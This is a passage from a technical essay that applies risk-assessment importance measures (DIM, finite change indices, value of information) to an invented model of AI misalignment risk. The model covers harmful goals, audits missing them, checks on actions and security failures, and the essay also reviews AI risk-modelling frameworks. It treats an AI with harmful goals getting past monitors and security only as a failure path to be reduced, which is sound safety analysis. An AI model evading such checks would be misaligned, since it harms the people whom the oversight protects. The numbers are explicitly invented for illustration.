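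The last column still wrongly ranks m above u, because DIM uses the slope at baseline. The error is also harder to see when the results are expressed as shares. The four first-order effects add up to a fall of 0.0116, about twice the entire baseline risk, but the shares don't show this total.

### Groups and mismatched units

DIM is additive, so the DIM of a group is the sum of its members' DIMs. Borgonovo and Apostolakis point out that Fussell-Vesely importance, RAW, Birnbaum importance and criticality importance all lack this property. Borgonovo found that Birnbaum and criticality importance cannot be estimated for a group, while the group's DIM requires no extra model runs. With equal changes, for example, each check has a DIM of 0.0722, and the three together have 0.217, the value for m.

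Additivity makes it easy to compare programmes as well as projects. With research-sized changes, the two directions that act before deployment (training and audits) have a combined DIM of 0.465, and the two that act afterwards (checks and security) have 0.535. But these sums contain the same first-order error as their parts, and they rank the programmes in the wrong order. According to the full formula, success in both pre-deployment directions would remove 80% of the risk, and success in both post-deployment directions would remove 74%.

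DIM also helps when parameters have different units. Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues give an example with two components, each with a lifetime that depends on a scale, whose value depends on the unit of time, and a shape, which is a pure number. The derivative of the system's average lifetime is larger for the first component's scale than for the second's (0.521 against 0.106) but smaller for its shape (0.028 against 0.096), so these derivatives don't show which component matters more.

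When each parameter changes by the same percentage, the DIMs are 0.57 for the first component's scale and 0.04 for its shape, and 0.23 for the second component's scale and 0.16 for its shape. Adding them gives 0.61 for the first component and 0.39 for the second.

The units cancel because DIM multiplies each derivative by a change in the same parameter. If the security parameter s comes from a failure rate, the derivative with respect to that rate is 0.0343 when the rate is measured per year and 0.41 when it is measured per month. Halving the rate lowers it by about 0.0101 per year, or 0.00084 per month, and the first-order effect is 0.00035 either way.

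The units problem remains if we assume equal changes, because a change of 0.01 per year in a rate and a change of 0.01 in a probability have different units. Assuming equal percentage changes solves the problem, but this is a convention and no more likely to describe what research would achieve.

### Adding the interactions

DIM ignores interactions, in which changing one parameter changes the importance of another. Joint importance measures the interaction between two events as the derivative of one event's Birnbaum importance with respect to the other's probability, ∂²R/∂xi∂xj. For harmful goals and failed audits it is 0.1425, so raising u by 0.10 raises the importance of a by 0.01425. For a single check and security failure it is −0.01, so each matters less when the other is more likely.

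Borgonovo, in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants*, traces how researchers added interactions to DIM. Zio and Podofillini included pairs of events in 2006. Write Bi for the Birnbaum importance of event i, Jij for the joint importance of i and j, and Δi for the change in the event's probability. Then

Second-order DIM of i = [Bi·Δi + sum over j of Jij·Δi·Δj] / [sum of all Bj·Δj + sum over all pairs of Jjk·Δj·Δk]

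In 2008 Do Van, Barros and Berenguer extended the formula to groups of any size k. Neither version is additive, because the interaction between two events counts towards the importance of both.

The extensions did not establish how many orders an analyst needs. Borgonovo answered that the series needs at most as many orders as there are events to be exact, because the change in risk is a finite sum. If the analyst approximates the risk by adding the cut sets' probabilities, the series ends sooner, at the order equal to the number of events in the largest minimal cut set. Borgonovo therefore defined a total-order importance that includes every term containing a given event.

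Borgonovo's example is a system that fails only if all three of its components fail. The table gives the results when each failure probability rises by 0.2. He reports the total-order values, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Component | Initial failure probability | DIM | Second order | Total order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.326 | 0.864 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.652 | 0.931 | 0.955 |
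| 3 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.401 |

DIM assigns the third component almost no importance, but the increase in risk would be 40% smaller if that component's failure probability stayed at 0.30 while the others rose. The second-order measure omits most of this effect because it excludes the three-way interaction, which accounts for 35% of the increase. For very small changes, the three measures give the same values.

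In the AI example, a series that stops too early gives poor estimates. The next table shows the estimated fall in risk if all four research directions succeed, with the three checks treated as separate events.

| Highest order included | Estimated fall in risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01165 |
| 2 | 0.00258 |
| 3 | 0.00598 |
| 4 | 0.00537 |
| 5 | 0.00541 |
| 6 (exact) | 0.00541 |

The first-order estimate is more than twice the true fall. Adding pairwise interactions gives the second-order estimate, which is less than half the true fall. An analyst who wants to include interactions at this scale should include all of them, which is easier than including only some.

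### Finite change sensitivity indices

Borgonovo's finite change sensitivity indices divide the exact change in risk between two points, here the baseline and the point where all the research has succeeded. They need no derivatives. The index for one parameter is the change in risk when it alone changes:

Individual effect of xi = R(only xi changed) − R(baseline)

Papers also call this the first-order index, but unlike a first-order estimate from a derivative, it is exact. The index for a pair is whatever the two individual effects don't explain:

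Interaction of xi and xj = R(xi and xj changed) − R(baseline) − individual effect of xi − individual effect of xj

Larger groups follow the same pattern, and all the indices together add up to the exact change.

For example, safer training alone changes the risk by −0.00114, and better audits alone change it by −0.004275. Both together change it by −0.00456, so their interaction is +0.000855. The interaction is positive because it corrects for the overlap between the two improvements, which the sum of their separate effects counts twice.

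The total-order index of a parameter is the sum of its individual effect and all its interactions. With four parameters there are 15 indices, and each parameter appears in eight of them. The analyst doesn't have to calculate them separately, because

Total-order index of xi = R(all changed) − R(all changed except xi)

Both risks on the right contain every index that does not involve xi, so the subtraction cancels those and leaves only the indices that do. Borgonovo's *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) describes this as working backwards. The analyst starts from the point where all the parameters have changed, returns one to its baseline value, and reverses the sign of the resulting change in risk. The method works for any formula, including one that is cubic in m.

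For n parameters, the whole calculation takes 2n + 2 runs of the model:

- one run at baseline
- n runs with one parameter changed
- one run with every parameter changed
- n runs with every parameter changed except one

The AI example therefore takes 10 runs. Calculating every interaction separately would take 2ⁿ runs, which is 16 for four parameters but over a billion for 30. Subtracting a parameter's individual effect from its total-order index gives the combined effect of its interactions. Dividing any of these quantities by the overall change in risk gives its share of that change.

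The combined figure can hide interactions that cancel. Borgonovo warns that in a model where an input can either raise or lower the result, a figure near zero doesn't prove that interactions are absent. Security in the AI example shows a similar, small effect, since better checks make security research more valuable and better audits make it less valuable.

### If all four directions succeed

If all four research directions succeed, the risk falls from 0.0057 to 0.000294, a reduction of 0.005406 or about 95%.

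| Research direction | Reduction if it alone succeeds | Share of the full reduction | Reduction lost if it alone fails | Total-order share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better audits | 0.004275 | 0.791 | 0.000882 | 0.163 |
| Better checking method | 0.003842 | 0.711 | 0.000776 | 0.144 |
| Safer training | 0.001140 | 0.211 | 0.000073 | 0.0136 |
| Better security | 0.000350 | 0.065 | 0.000078 | 0.0144 |

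The individual effects add to 178% of the actual reduction, because they count overlapping benefits more than once. The total-order shares add to only 33%, because each direction gets credit only for the risk the other three would leave in place. Neither column can therefore be used to divide the credit for the whole programme.

Audits and checks keep their ranks, but training and security swap. Training removes a fifth of the remaining risk, while better security halves the part that depends on a security failure. Better checks raise that part's share of the risk from 12% to 42%, so halving it removes 21%, slightly more than training does. Better audits don't contribute to the swap because they reduce the benefits of training and security by the same proportion.

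Training and security swap ranks only if m falls below about 0.308, and the assumed value is 0.30, so a reviewer should treat them as tied in this scenario. The total-order shares are much stronger evidence that both would add very little to successful work on audits and checks.

A funder who sees small total-order shares may also cut too much. The programme would lose 16% of its risk reduction without the audit research and 14% without the research on checks. If both were cut, it would lose 74%, not the roughly 31% obtained by adding the two shares, because each makes up for the absence of the other when only one is cut. Borgonovo and Smith show that an analyst can get the right figure with one extra run by treating the group as one parameter in the total-order formula.

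### NASA's lunar mission study

Borgonovo and Smith applied these indices to a risk model NASA developed to plan a crewed mission to the Moon. The model divides the mission into eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth, and covers two outcomes, loss of the crew and loss of the mission. It has about 800 basic events, of which 393 remained after the software discarded extremely unlikely cut sets.

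The researchers increased the events' probabilities according to the uncertainty in each, then divided the resulting increase in risk among the events. The 788 runs took a few seconds on a personal computer. The researchers identified the events only by number, for confidentiality.

| Event | Individual share of the increase | Total-order share |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.34% | about 35% |
| 143 | 0.6% | about 33% |
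| 374 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

Event 374 ranks first by individual effect, but preventing its probability from rising would avoid about a sixth of the increase in risk. Preventing the rise in event 152 would avoid about a third, although that event has almost no effect when it changes alone. A manager who varied one event at a time would therefore have concentrated on event 374 instead of event 152.

Interactions mattered for most of the other events too, making up at least 10% of the total-order index for 342 of the 393. The researchers also grouped the events into 15 systems, few enough to calculate every interaction in about an hour. The largest contribution came from the interaction between two systems, and improving either one would eliminate it.

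The two rankings agree even less in a nuclear example. Borgonovo studied a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, a US research reactor, by moving 44 event probabilities and the frequency with which the accident starts from low to high values. That frequency ranked first by both measures. For the basic events, however, the correlation between the individual and total-order rankings was −0.03, practically zero. Having one pump out of service ranked 13th by individual effect and second by total order.

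### The interaction threshold

Interactions involve products of changes, so they become negligible when the changes are small enough. To find when interactions start to matter, Borgonovo and Smith repeated the lunar analysis with 14 sizes of change. They counted interactions as relevant once they made up 10% of at least one event's total-order index, which happened when the probabilities changed by about 0.004 on average. For smaller changes, varying one event at a time was good enough.

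The figure of 0.004 applies only to that model and that 10% criterion, but analysts can repeat the procedure for others. If all four directions in the AI example achieve the same fraction of their planned changes, interactions reach 10% of the total-order index for training when that fraction is only about 5%, an average change of about 0.007. Any programme worth funding would achieve more than this, so the analyst has to decide what will happen to the other parameters before ranking the directions.

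### Why increases amplify and reductions overlap

Research is meant to reduce probabilities, and interactions make such reductions less valuable than they look. The lunar study does not show otherwise, because it examined increases in probability, where interactions have the opposite effect.

The difference arises because, as Borgonovo and Smith prove, reversing every change in a multilinear model reverses the signs of the individual effects but not those of the interactions between pairs. The interaction between a and u is +0.001425 whether both rise by half or both fall by half, so it increases the harm when safeguards deteriorate together and reduces the gain when they improve together.

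For increases, total-order shares usually add up to more than 1. Borgonovo and Smith give an example in which an accident requires a starting event, with a frequency of 0.1 per year, and a failed barrier, with a probability of 0.1. If the frequency rises by 0.07 and the probability by 0.08, the total-order shares are 0.61 and 0.66. Holding either one at its original value would prevent that share of the increase, including the part due to their interaction. For reductions in a chain of necessary events, the total-order shares add up to less than 1.

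An event that seems minor when it changes alone can therefore be very important for preventing deterioration, as event 152 was, but this does not make it a good research target. In the AI example, every direction's total-order index is smaller than its individual effect.

### Which index to use

The choice depends on what the funder expects to happen to the other research directions. If only one direction will receive funding and the other parameters will stay at baseline, the individual effect is the right measure, and it gives the same order as the recalculated ranking.

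If the other three directions will succeed anyway, perhaps because other organisations are paying for them, the total-order index is the right one because it gives the additional risk reduction from funding the remaining direction. Audits still come first, but they are worth only about a fifth as much as they would be alone, and training is worth about 6% as much.

Most decisions fall between these two cases. If the funder expects some of the other directions to succeed, the analyst can put their new values into the model, treat the result as a new baseline, and recalculate. The same method works for choosing projects one after another, as in the table, where each step assumes the earlier directions have succeeded.

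| Step | Best remaining direction | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better audits | 0.004275 |
| 2 | Better checking method | 0.000960 |
| 3 | Better security | 0.000097 |
| 4 | Safer training | 0.000073 |

At the third step, training would have removed 0.000093, only slightly less than security, so the choice between them would depend on small differences in cost. The first two steps provide almost 97% of the full reduction. The individual effects, the total-order indices and this sequence would all lead a funder with money for two projects to choose audits and checks.

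## Ranking when the size of the change is uncertain

The rankings so far assume that the analyst knows where each parameter starts and how far research will move it. In practice both are uncertain, and the two uncertainties affect a ranking differently. If research on one direction fails, only that direction loses its benefit, but a wrong baseline value makes the calculated total risk wrong, and usually the calculated benefit of every direction too.

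Engineers call both of these epistemic uncertainty, because they come from a lack of knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the events themselves, and R already includes it. The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on nuclear risk assessment, divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Giving the inputs ranges instead of single values addresses only parameter uncertainty.

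### Expected risk reduction

If a project either succeeds or changes nothing, its expected risk reduction is the chance of success times the reduction if it succeeds. The chances of success below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Research direction | Reduction if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better checking method | 67.4% | 50% | 33.7% |
| Better audits | 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
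| Safer training | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Better security | 6.1% | 90% | 5.5% |

Research on checks now leads by a wide margin. To match it, audit research would need a 0.337/0.75 = 45% chance of success. With a 30% chance, even perfect audits would remove only 30% of the risk on average, so lowering the miss rate further would not close the gap. When success was certain, audit research needed only to bring the miss rate below 0.130 to lead.

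The benefit of funding both projects also depends on whether they tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes are independent, the pair removes 48.6% of the risk on average. If instead both depend on the same scientific advance, so that audit research succeeds only when research on checks does, the average falls to 41.0%. Each project still has the same chance of success, but the two are more likely to fail together.

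### When an average change is enough

For a single event, the analyst needs only the average of the possible new probabilities. Risk is a straight line in the event's probability q, so the average risk is

E[R] = R(0) + B·E[q]

where E means the average over the possible values and B is the Birnbaum importance. Audit research leaves u at 0.10 with a chance of 30% and at 0.40 with a chance of 70%, an average of 0.31. The risk at u = 0.31 is 0.01425 × 0.31 = 0.00442, which is 22.5% below the baseline, the same as in the table. Two experts who disagree about the range but agree on the average will get the same expected reduction.

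The average may differ from an expert's central estimate. Suppose an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for u after a successful project are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.25. A common approximation, the extended Pearson-Tukey rule, weights the outer values by 0.185 each and the middle one by 0.63. The average is then 0.117, because the high value is further from the middle than the low one, so using 0.10 would slightly overstate the benefit.

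For m, the average is not enough. Research on checks gives an even chance of 0.30 or 0.50, an average of 0.40. Putting m = 0.40 into the formula gives a risk of 0.00331 and a reduction of 42%, but the correct expected reduction is 33.7%. To see why, write the two outcomes as μ − d and μ + d, where μ is their average. The average of their cubes is

[(μ − d)³ + (μ + d)³] / 2 = μ³ + 3μd²

With μ = 0.40 and d = 0.10, this is 0.064 + 0.012 = 0.076. Putting the average into the formula leaves out the 0.012. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any convex function's values (one whose graph bends upwards) is at least as high as its value at the average input.

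The mistake can reverse a ranking. If audit research had a 50% chance of success, its expected reduction would be 37.5%, which is more than the correct figure for checks but less than the mistaken figure of 42%.

Convexity also means that a certain reduction in m lowers expected risk more than an uncertain reduction with the same average. Research that was certain to lower m to 0.40 would remove the full 42%. Three projects, each studying a different checking method for one of the three checks, would also remove the full 42% on average if each had an independent 50% chance of lowering its check's miss rate to 0.30. Because the outcomes would be independent, the average of the product of the miss rates would equal the product of their averages.

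When risk is a concave function of a parameter, using the parameter's average value understates the expected benefit. Suppose security failures occur at a rate of 1.6 per year, and research has an even chance of halving that rate or leaving it unchanged. The expected risk reduction is 0.00433, but using the average rate of 1.2 gives 0.00348, which is about 20% too low.

### One unknown behind three events

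Uncertainty about a baseline can change the estimate of the total risk. Suppose nobody knows how well the checking method works, and m is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average is still 0.50, but the average of m³ is (0.008 + 0.512)/2 = 0.26 instead of 0.125. The expected baseline risk is therefore

0.04 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.26) = 0.0110

which is almost twice the original 0.0057. The increase comes from using one unknown for three events. If the checks used different methods, each independently equally likely to miss 20% or 80% of harmful actions, the expected risk would still be 0.0057. With a shared method, there is an even chance that all three checks are poor, and those cases contribute almost all of the expected risk.

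This matters when a decision depends on a limit. *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Zhu, 2004) describes three ways to compare a risk estimate with a guideline, using a point estimate, the mean or a confidence level. With a limit of 0.01, the example passes on the point estimate of 0.0057 but fails on the mean of 0.0110. It also fails if the developer wants 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, because the risk has an even chance of being 0.0209.

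Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, prove that the point estimate equals the mean under three conditions:

- each event's probability depends on a parameter of its own
- the analyst's uncertainties about those parameters are independent
- the value used for each event's probability is the average of its possible values

The shared checks violate the first condition. Analysts can also violate the third without noticing if they average failure rates instead of probabilities. In one of Borgonovo and Smith's examples, a system fails only if all three of its components fail, and the point estimate of its failure probability is 0.036. When they gave each failure rate a wide range centred on its original average, the expected failure probability fell to 0.012. Uncertainty can therefore move the expected risk in either direction.

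Uncertainty about the baseline also affects how much risk research is expected to remove. Successful audit research removes 75% of the risk whatever m is, but the figure for research on checks depends on whether it lowers the odds of a miss or m itself by a constant factor. Lowering m from 0.50 to 0.30 divides the odds of a miss by 2.33. Dividing the odds by the same factor lowers m from 0.2 to 0.097 and from 0.8 to 0.632, which removes 48% of the expected risk. If the research instead lowers m by 40% from any starting value, it removes 73%.

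### How stable are the standard rankings?

Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization* (2008) measured how much parameter uncertainty disturbs rankings by importance measures, using the loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor. He gave the inputs wide ranges, with the 95th percentile at ten times the median, and drew 4,096 sets of values. For each pair of events, he recorded how often the one that originally ranked higher still did. A figure near 100% means that uncertainty rarely changes the order, while one below 50% means that the order reversed in most of the draws.

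By RAW, the events that tied for first at baseline ranked first in every draw. Only the middle of the list was uncertain, and some events there had a 30% chance of overtaking others ranked above them. By Fussell-Vesely importance, no event's rank was certain. The event that ranked first at baseline had a 28% to 46% chance of ranking below each of six others.

Much of this difference comes from the definitions. An event's own probability does not affect its rank by RAW but strongly affects its Fussell-Vesely importance, and in this study those probabilities were uncertain by a large factor. A ranking of research directions is likely to be closer to the unstable Fussell-Vesely case, because how much research can lower a probability depends on how high it is initially.

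Thresholds were also unreliable. One event had a baseline Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.062, above the threshold of 0.05, but fell below the threshold in 73% of draws. For eight events, the most likely safety category was less serious than the baseline category. This is probably because the ranges were skewed. When the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is ten times the median, a few very high values pull the mean above about 76% of draws.

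Borgonovo and Smith divided the average risk given that the event occurs by the average risk overall, rather than reporting a range of RAWs. They call this ratio epistemic RAW, and it gives a single ranking that accounts for the uncertainty.

Borgonovo and Smith tested epistemic RAW on NASA's lunar mission model. When they treated every event's probability as independent, epistemic RAW matched ordinary RAW apart from rounding. When similar components shared their uncertainty, the two measures differed, and one event's value rose from 10.6 to 15.9. The 51 events that could each cause a loss on their own still tied for first, but 322 of the other 342 active events changed rank, by about 13 places on average. They concluded that the ranking of the most important events was robust but that the rest needed checking one by one.

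That conclusion depends on the 51 events at the top of the ranking. Any event that is enough by itself to cause the loss has the highest possible RAW, whatever the other probabilities are. Layered AI safeguards may have no such event, and the example model has none, so the top of its ranking is less stable.

In the AI example, if a bug disables one check and the other two keep working as before, sharing the uncertainty about m lowers that check's RAW from 1.86 to 1.29. If testers instead find that the first check misses the harmful action for ordinary reasons, that is evidence against the common method, and it raises the chance that m is 0.8 from 50% to 80%. The ratio is then 1.93. Borgonovo and Smith note that analysts do not usually make this update when calculating RAW. Omitting it is correct when a bug disables the check, but wrong when a test shows that the check missed for ordinary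 reasons.

### A Monte Carlo ranking

A Monte Carlo calculation repeats the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. It can include both kinds of uncertainty in a ranking of research directions:

1. Draw a baseline value for every parameter, using one draw for a parameter that several events share.
2. For each direction, draw whether the research succeeds and how large the change is. Apply the change to the baseline value from step 1.
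3. Calculate the baseline risk, then the risk with each direction's change made alone.
4. Record each direction's risk reduction and which direction ranks first.
5. Repeat many times, then report each direction's mean reduction and how often it ranked first.

Each draw should include both the baseline and the change, because the effect of research depends on the starting point. Separate draws could pair a baseline of m = 0.2 with a successful outcome of m = 0.30, which would make better checks appear to increase the risk.

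Suppose m is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the other baselines are known, and the chances of success are as before. Successful research on checks divides the odds of a miss by 2.33. There are only 32 possible combinations, so the results below are exact.

| Research direction | Mean reduction | Share of expected baseline risk | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better checking method | 0.00262 | 23.8% | 19% |
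| Better audits | 0.00247 | 22.5% | 30% |
| Safer training | 0.00110 | 10.0% | 10% |
| Better security | 0.00027 | 2.4% | 39% |

In the remaining 2% of cases, all four projects fail.

Security ranks first most often but has by far the smallest mean reduction. It ranks first mostly when m is 0.2. Most harmful actions that get past the checks at that value do so through a security failure, so only audit research can reduce risk more, and it is unlikely to succeed. But the total risk in those cases is only 0.0011, and better security removes about 0.0004. When m is 0.8, the total risk is 0.0209, and successful research on checks removes 0.0102. Counting first places gives these cases equal weight, although the reduction is about 25 times as large when m is 0.8.

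A funder who wants to lower the probability of the catastrophe should therefore rank options by their mean reduction. How often each option ranks first is still worth reporting, because it shows how often a different choice would have been better in hindsight. Checks have the highest mean here, but they would be the best choice in only about one case in five.

The two measures can disagree even when every baseline is known. With m fixed at 0.50, audits rank first whenever audit research succeeds, while checks rank first only if check research succeeds and audit research fails. If audit research has a 33% to 45% chance of success, audits rank first more often, but checks have the higher mean reduction.

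Averaging percentages causes a similar mistake. Successful security research removes 36% of the risk when m is 0.2 and 1% when it is 0.8. Averaging these and multiplying by the 90% chance of success gives 16%, nearly seven times the correct share of 2.4%. The analyst should average the absolute reductions and then divide by the expected baseline risk.

Too few draws can also produce the wrong order. The means for checks and audits differ by only 0.00014. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.0002, and audits would rank above checks in roughly a quarter of runs. The formula is short enough to run 100,000 times in seconds, which lowers the standard error to 0.00002. But taking more draws does not test whether the odds scale is right. If research lowered m by the same proportion from either starting value, the expected reduction for checks would be 36% instead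 of 24%.

### Which uncertainty drives the spread

Once a model has uncertain inputs, many analysts calculate variance-based sensitivity indices, often called Sobol indices. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how widely the possible results are spread. The first-order index of an input is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value:

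First-order index of x = variance of E[R given x] / variance of R

The total-order index is the average share of the uncertainty in R that would remain if the analyst knew every input except x. These indices have the same names as the finite change sensitivity indices, but they divide up this uncertainty instead of a change in R.

Suppose a is also uncertain, equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, while u is known to be 0.40 and s to be 0.02. The first-order indices of the baseline risk are 64% for m and 20% for a. The interaction between them accounts for the remaining 16%, so the total-order indices are 80% for m and 36% for a. Both indices are zero for u and s.

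The index for u is zero because the analyst already knows that the audits miss harmful goals 40% of the time. Knowing this rate does not reduce it, and audit research would still remove 75% of the risk if it succeeded. Variance-based indices are useful for deciding which measurements would make the risk estimate more precise, but they do not rank research by how much safer it would make the AI model.

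The indices are only averages over the values a measurement might reveal, even when they are used to decide what to measure. If the analyst learned that a was 0.15, the variance would rise by 44%, because a higher a magnifies the effect of the remaining uncertainty about m.

### Whether learning something would change the decision

The break-even values showed where a better estimate could change a funder's choice. The value of information measures how much that estimate would be worth. It is the expected result of choosing with the estimate, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that the value of information, unlike other sensitivity measures, has an absolute meaning, so an analyst can say, for example, that eliminating the uncertainty about one factor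 is worth 5,000 euros.

Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, turned this idea into an importance measure called decision worth. It applies to yes-or-no decisions with a limit on acceptable risk, such as whether to license a reactor. If T is the limit, the decision-maker accepts the system when R is below T, and Borgonovo and Cillo treat rejecting it as equivalent to accepting a risk of exactly T. For an event with probability q, the measure is then

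Decision worth = min(R, T) − [q·min(R(1), T) + (1 − q)·min(R(0), T)]

where min means the smaller of the two values. The first term is the result of deciding now. The bracket is the average result of deciding after learning whether the event will occur. An analyst who already has RAW and RRW can calculate the measure without running the model again, because R(1) is RAW times R and R(0) is R divided by RRW.

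The table applies it to a developer deciding whether to deploy the AI model, with the original baseline risk of 0.0057 and two possible limits.

| Event | Decision worth if the limit is 0.004 | Decision worth if the limit is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 0.0036 | 0.0047 |
| Audits miss them | 0.0024 | 0.0017 |
| First check misses the action | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Security failure | 0 | 0.0006 |

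With a limit of 0.004, the developer would not deploy. Security has no decision worth because the risk would still be 0.0050 even if security could not fail. With a limit of 0.01, the developer would deploy, and learning that security would fail would reverse the decision. Security then ranks above the first check because a miss by one check would raise the risk only to 0.0106, barely over the limit.

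Borgonovo and Cillo also applied the measure to the Advanced Test Reactor. When the risk limit was below the reactor's calculated risk, only the failure of the third pump had any decision worth, although the standard measures also rated other events as significant. The design would have become acceptable only if that pump were perfectly reliable.

They advise using RRW instead to find the component with the most room for improvement. So decision worth doesn't rank research directions either. But the value of information also applies to choosing which research to fund, if the analyst replaces the limit with the available projects.

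Suppose the funder can pay for one direction, with a and m uncertain as above and training research lowering a by a fifth from either starting value. The best choice now is research on checks, with an expected reduction of 0.00262. Suppose the funder could learn in advance whether audit research would succeed. There is a 30% chance that it would, in which case the funder would choose audits and expect a reduction of 0.00824. Otherwise the funder would stay with checks. The expected reduction across both cases is 0.00431, so the information is worth 0.00169, or 15.4% of the expected baseline risk.

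The next table compares this with the other unknowns.

| Unknown | Share of the variance in baseline risk | Value of learning it before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether audit research would succeed | 0 | 15.4% |
| Whether research on checks would succeed | 0 | 11.3% |
| m (each check misses) | 64% | 1.0% |
| a (harmful goals) | 20% | 0 |

The two rankings are almost opposite. As in the break-even calculation, a cancels out, so learning it would never change the choice. Learning m would change the choice from checks to security half the time, when m turned out to be 0.2. Learning m is still worth little because the total risk is already low in those cases.

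No real study could show for certain whether research will succeed. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that the value of fully resolving an uncertainty is an upper limit on the value of any study of it. Suppose a pilot project predicted the outcome of audit research correctly 80% of the time, both when the research would succeed and when it would fail. A positive result would raise the chance of success from 30% to 63%, enough to rank audit research first. The pilot would be worth 8.9% of the expected baseline risk, a little over half the value of knowing the outcome for certain. That is more than three times the expected benefit of security research and nearly as much as that of training research.

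## Judging whether an AI risk model can support a ranking

The example model suits ranking because each line of research changes one parameter and a short formula gives the new risk. For a real decision, an analyst has to build such a model or adapt a published one. Most of the quantitative approaches published in 2025 and 2026 also serve other purposes, such as deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy. A model can support a ranking only if the safeguards that research would improve have their own parameters and the analyst can change those parameters and recalculate the risk.

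| Approach | Can the analyst change a parameter and recalculate? | Do safeguards have their own parameters? | Sensitivity or importance results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework by Wisakanto and colleagues | Only if the assessors recorded a probability for each step | No, they serve as evidence or assumptions | Assessors note sensitivities scenario by scenario |
| *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* | Yes | Mostly not, because step probabilities already include them | Left to a companion paper on cyber attacks |
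| Cyber risk network described by Jackson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Proposed as a way to check such models |

The numerical results mentioned in these sources concern cyber attacks. None of the sources reports an importance ranking for safeguards against misalignment, so an analyst could use their methods but would have to produce that ranking.

### Risk levels in broad bands

In the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors write out the steps by which an AI system could cause harm and estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. They place the combined probability in a likelihood band, usually a factor of ten wide, and choose one of six severity levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". A table converts each combination of likelihood band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

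Safeguards affect these estimates only indirectly. If testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, for example, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence about one step. If research lowered the rate to 10%, they would have to judge the step again, because no formula converts the rate into an estimate for that step.

The bands cause a bigger problem. The next table puts the example's results into them, assuming a globally catastrophic outcome.

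| Research that succeeds | Risk | Likelihood band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0057 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Better security | 0.00535 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Safer training | 0.00456 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Better checking method | 0.00186 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Better audits | 0.00143 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8 |
| All four | 0.00029 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 8 |

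Audits remove 75% of the risk and checks remove 67%, but either one leaves the risk in the same band as doing nothing. Even success in all four directions, which removes 95%, leaves the risk level at 8. Lowering it to 7 would require removing about 98%.

Near the edge of a band, risk levels instead overstate small improvements. When m is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the expected baseline risk is 0.0110, just above the bottom of the level 9 band. Safer training lowers the risk to 0.0088 and better audits lower it to 0.0027. Both results fall in level 8, so a 20% reduction and a 75% reduction receive the same rating.

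The report card loses further detail because it shows only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. If assessors entered the example's two cut sets as separate scenarios, eliminating security failures would not change that level, since the more likely path would remain.

The framework can still be useful for ranking. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over precision, and a broad search for hazards can find paths that a fixed tree leaves out. An analyst could use the framework for that search, then rank research with the step probabilities behind the bands. Giving the baseline as a band also does little harm if the reductions remain percentages, as in "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, reduced by 75%", which gives the research's effect precisely even though the total is vague.

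### Elicited probabilities and simulation

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, splits the risk from cyber attacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each parameter, and a simulation combines them into a range for the annual risk.

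Each simulation run draws all its values from one expert's estimates, so the same method could show whether a ranking depends on which expert the analyst believes. But the estimates are slow to produce, since one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field.

The parameters in such a model don't correspond neatly to safeguards. When experts estimate the probability of a step, they consider which existing defences would still work, so the estimate combines the effects of all of them. An analyst can halve any such probability and recalculate the risk, but can't tell which safeguard would have to improve, or by how much, to halve it.

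The remedy is to split the step so that the safeguard has its own event. However, the SaferAI paper acknowledges that experts who estimate narrow components may each picture a different attack, so their combined estimates may not describe a coherent scenario. It is therefore best to split only the steps that the research being compared would change.

The paper also proposes a sensitivity analysis to find which parameter's uncertainty contributes most to the upper risk estimate. Like the variance-based indices, this analysis helps researchers decide what to measure next but doesn't rank research.

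Misalignment is harder to model this way than misuse. For misuse, SaferAI's analysts first use historical records to estimate how often attacks succeed without AI, then ask experts what AI adds. Loss of control has no such baseline, so analysts have to rely on judgement for more of the numbers.

The cyber network that Jackson and colleagues describe comes closest to supporting a ranking, because it includes defences as separate events. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events whose probabilities it affects. The arrows can't form loops, so a standard network can't show attackers adapting to a new defence and defenders responding in turn. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024.

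### Why the same arithmetic applies to Bayesian networks

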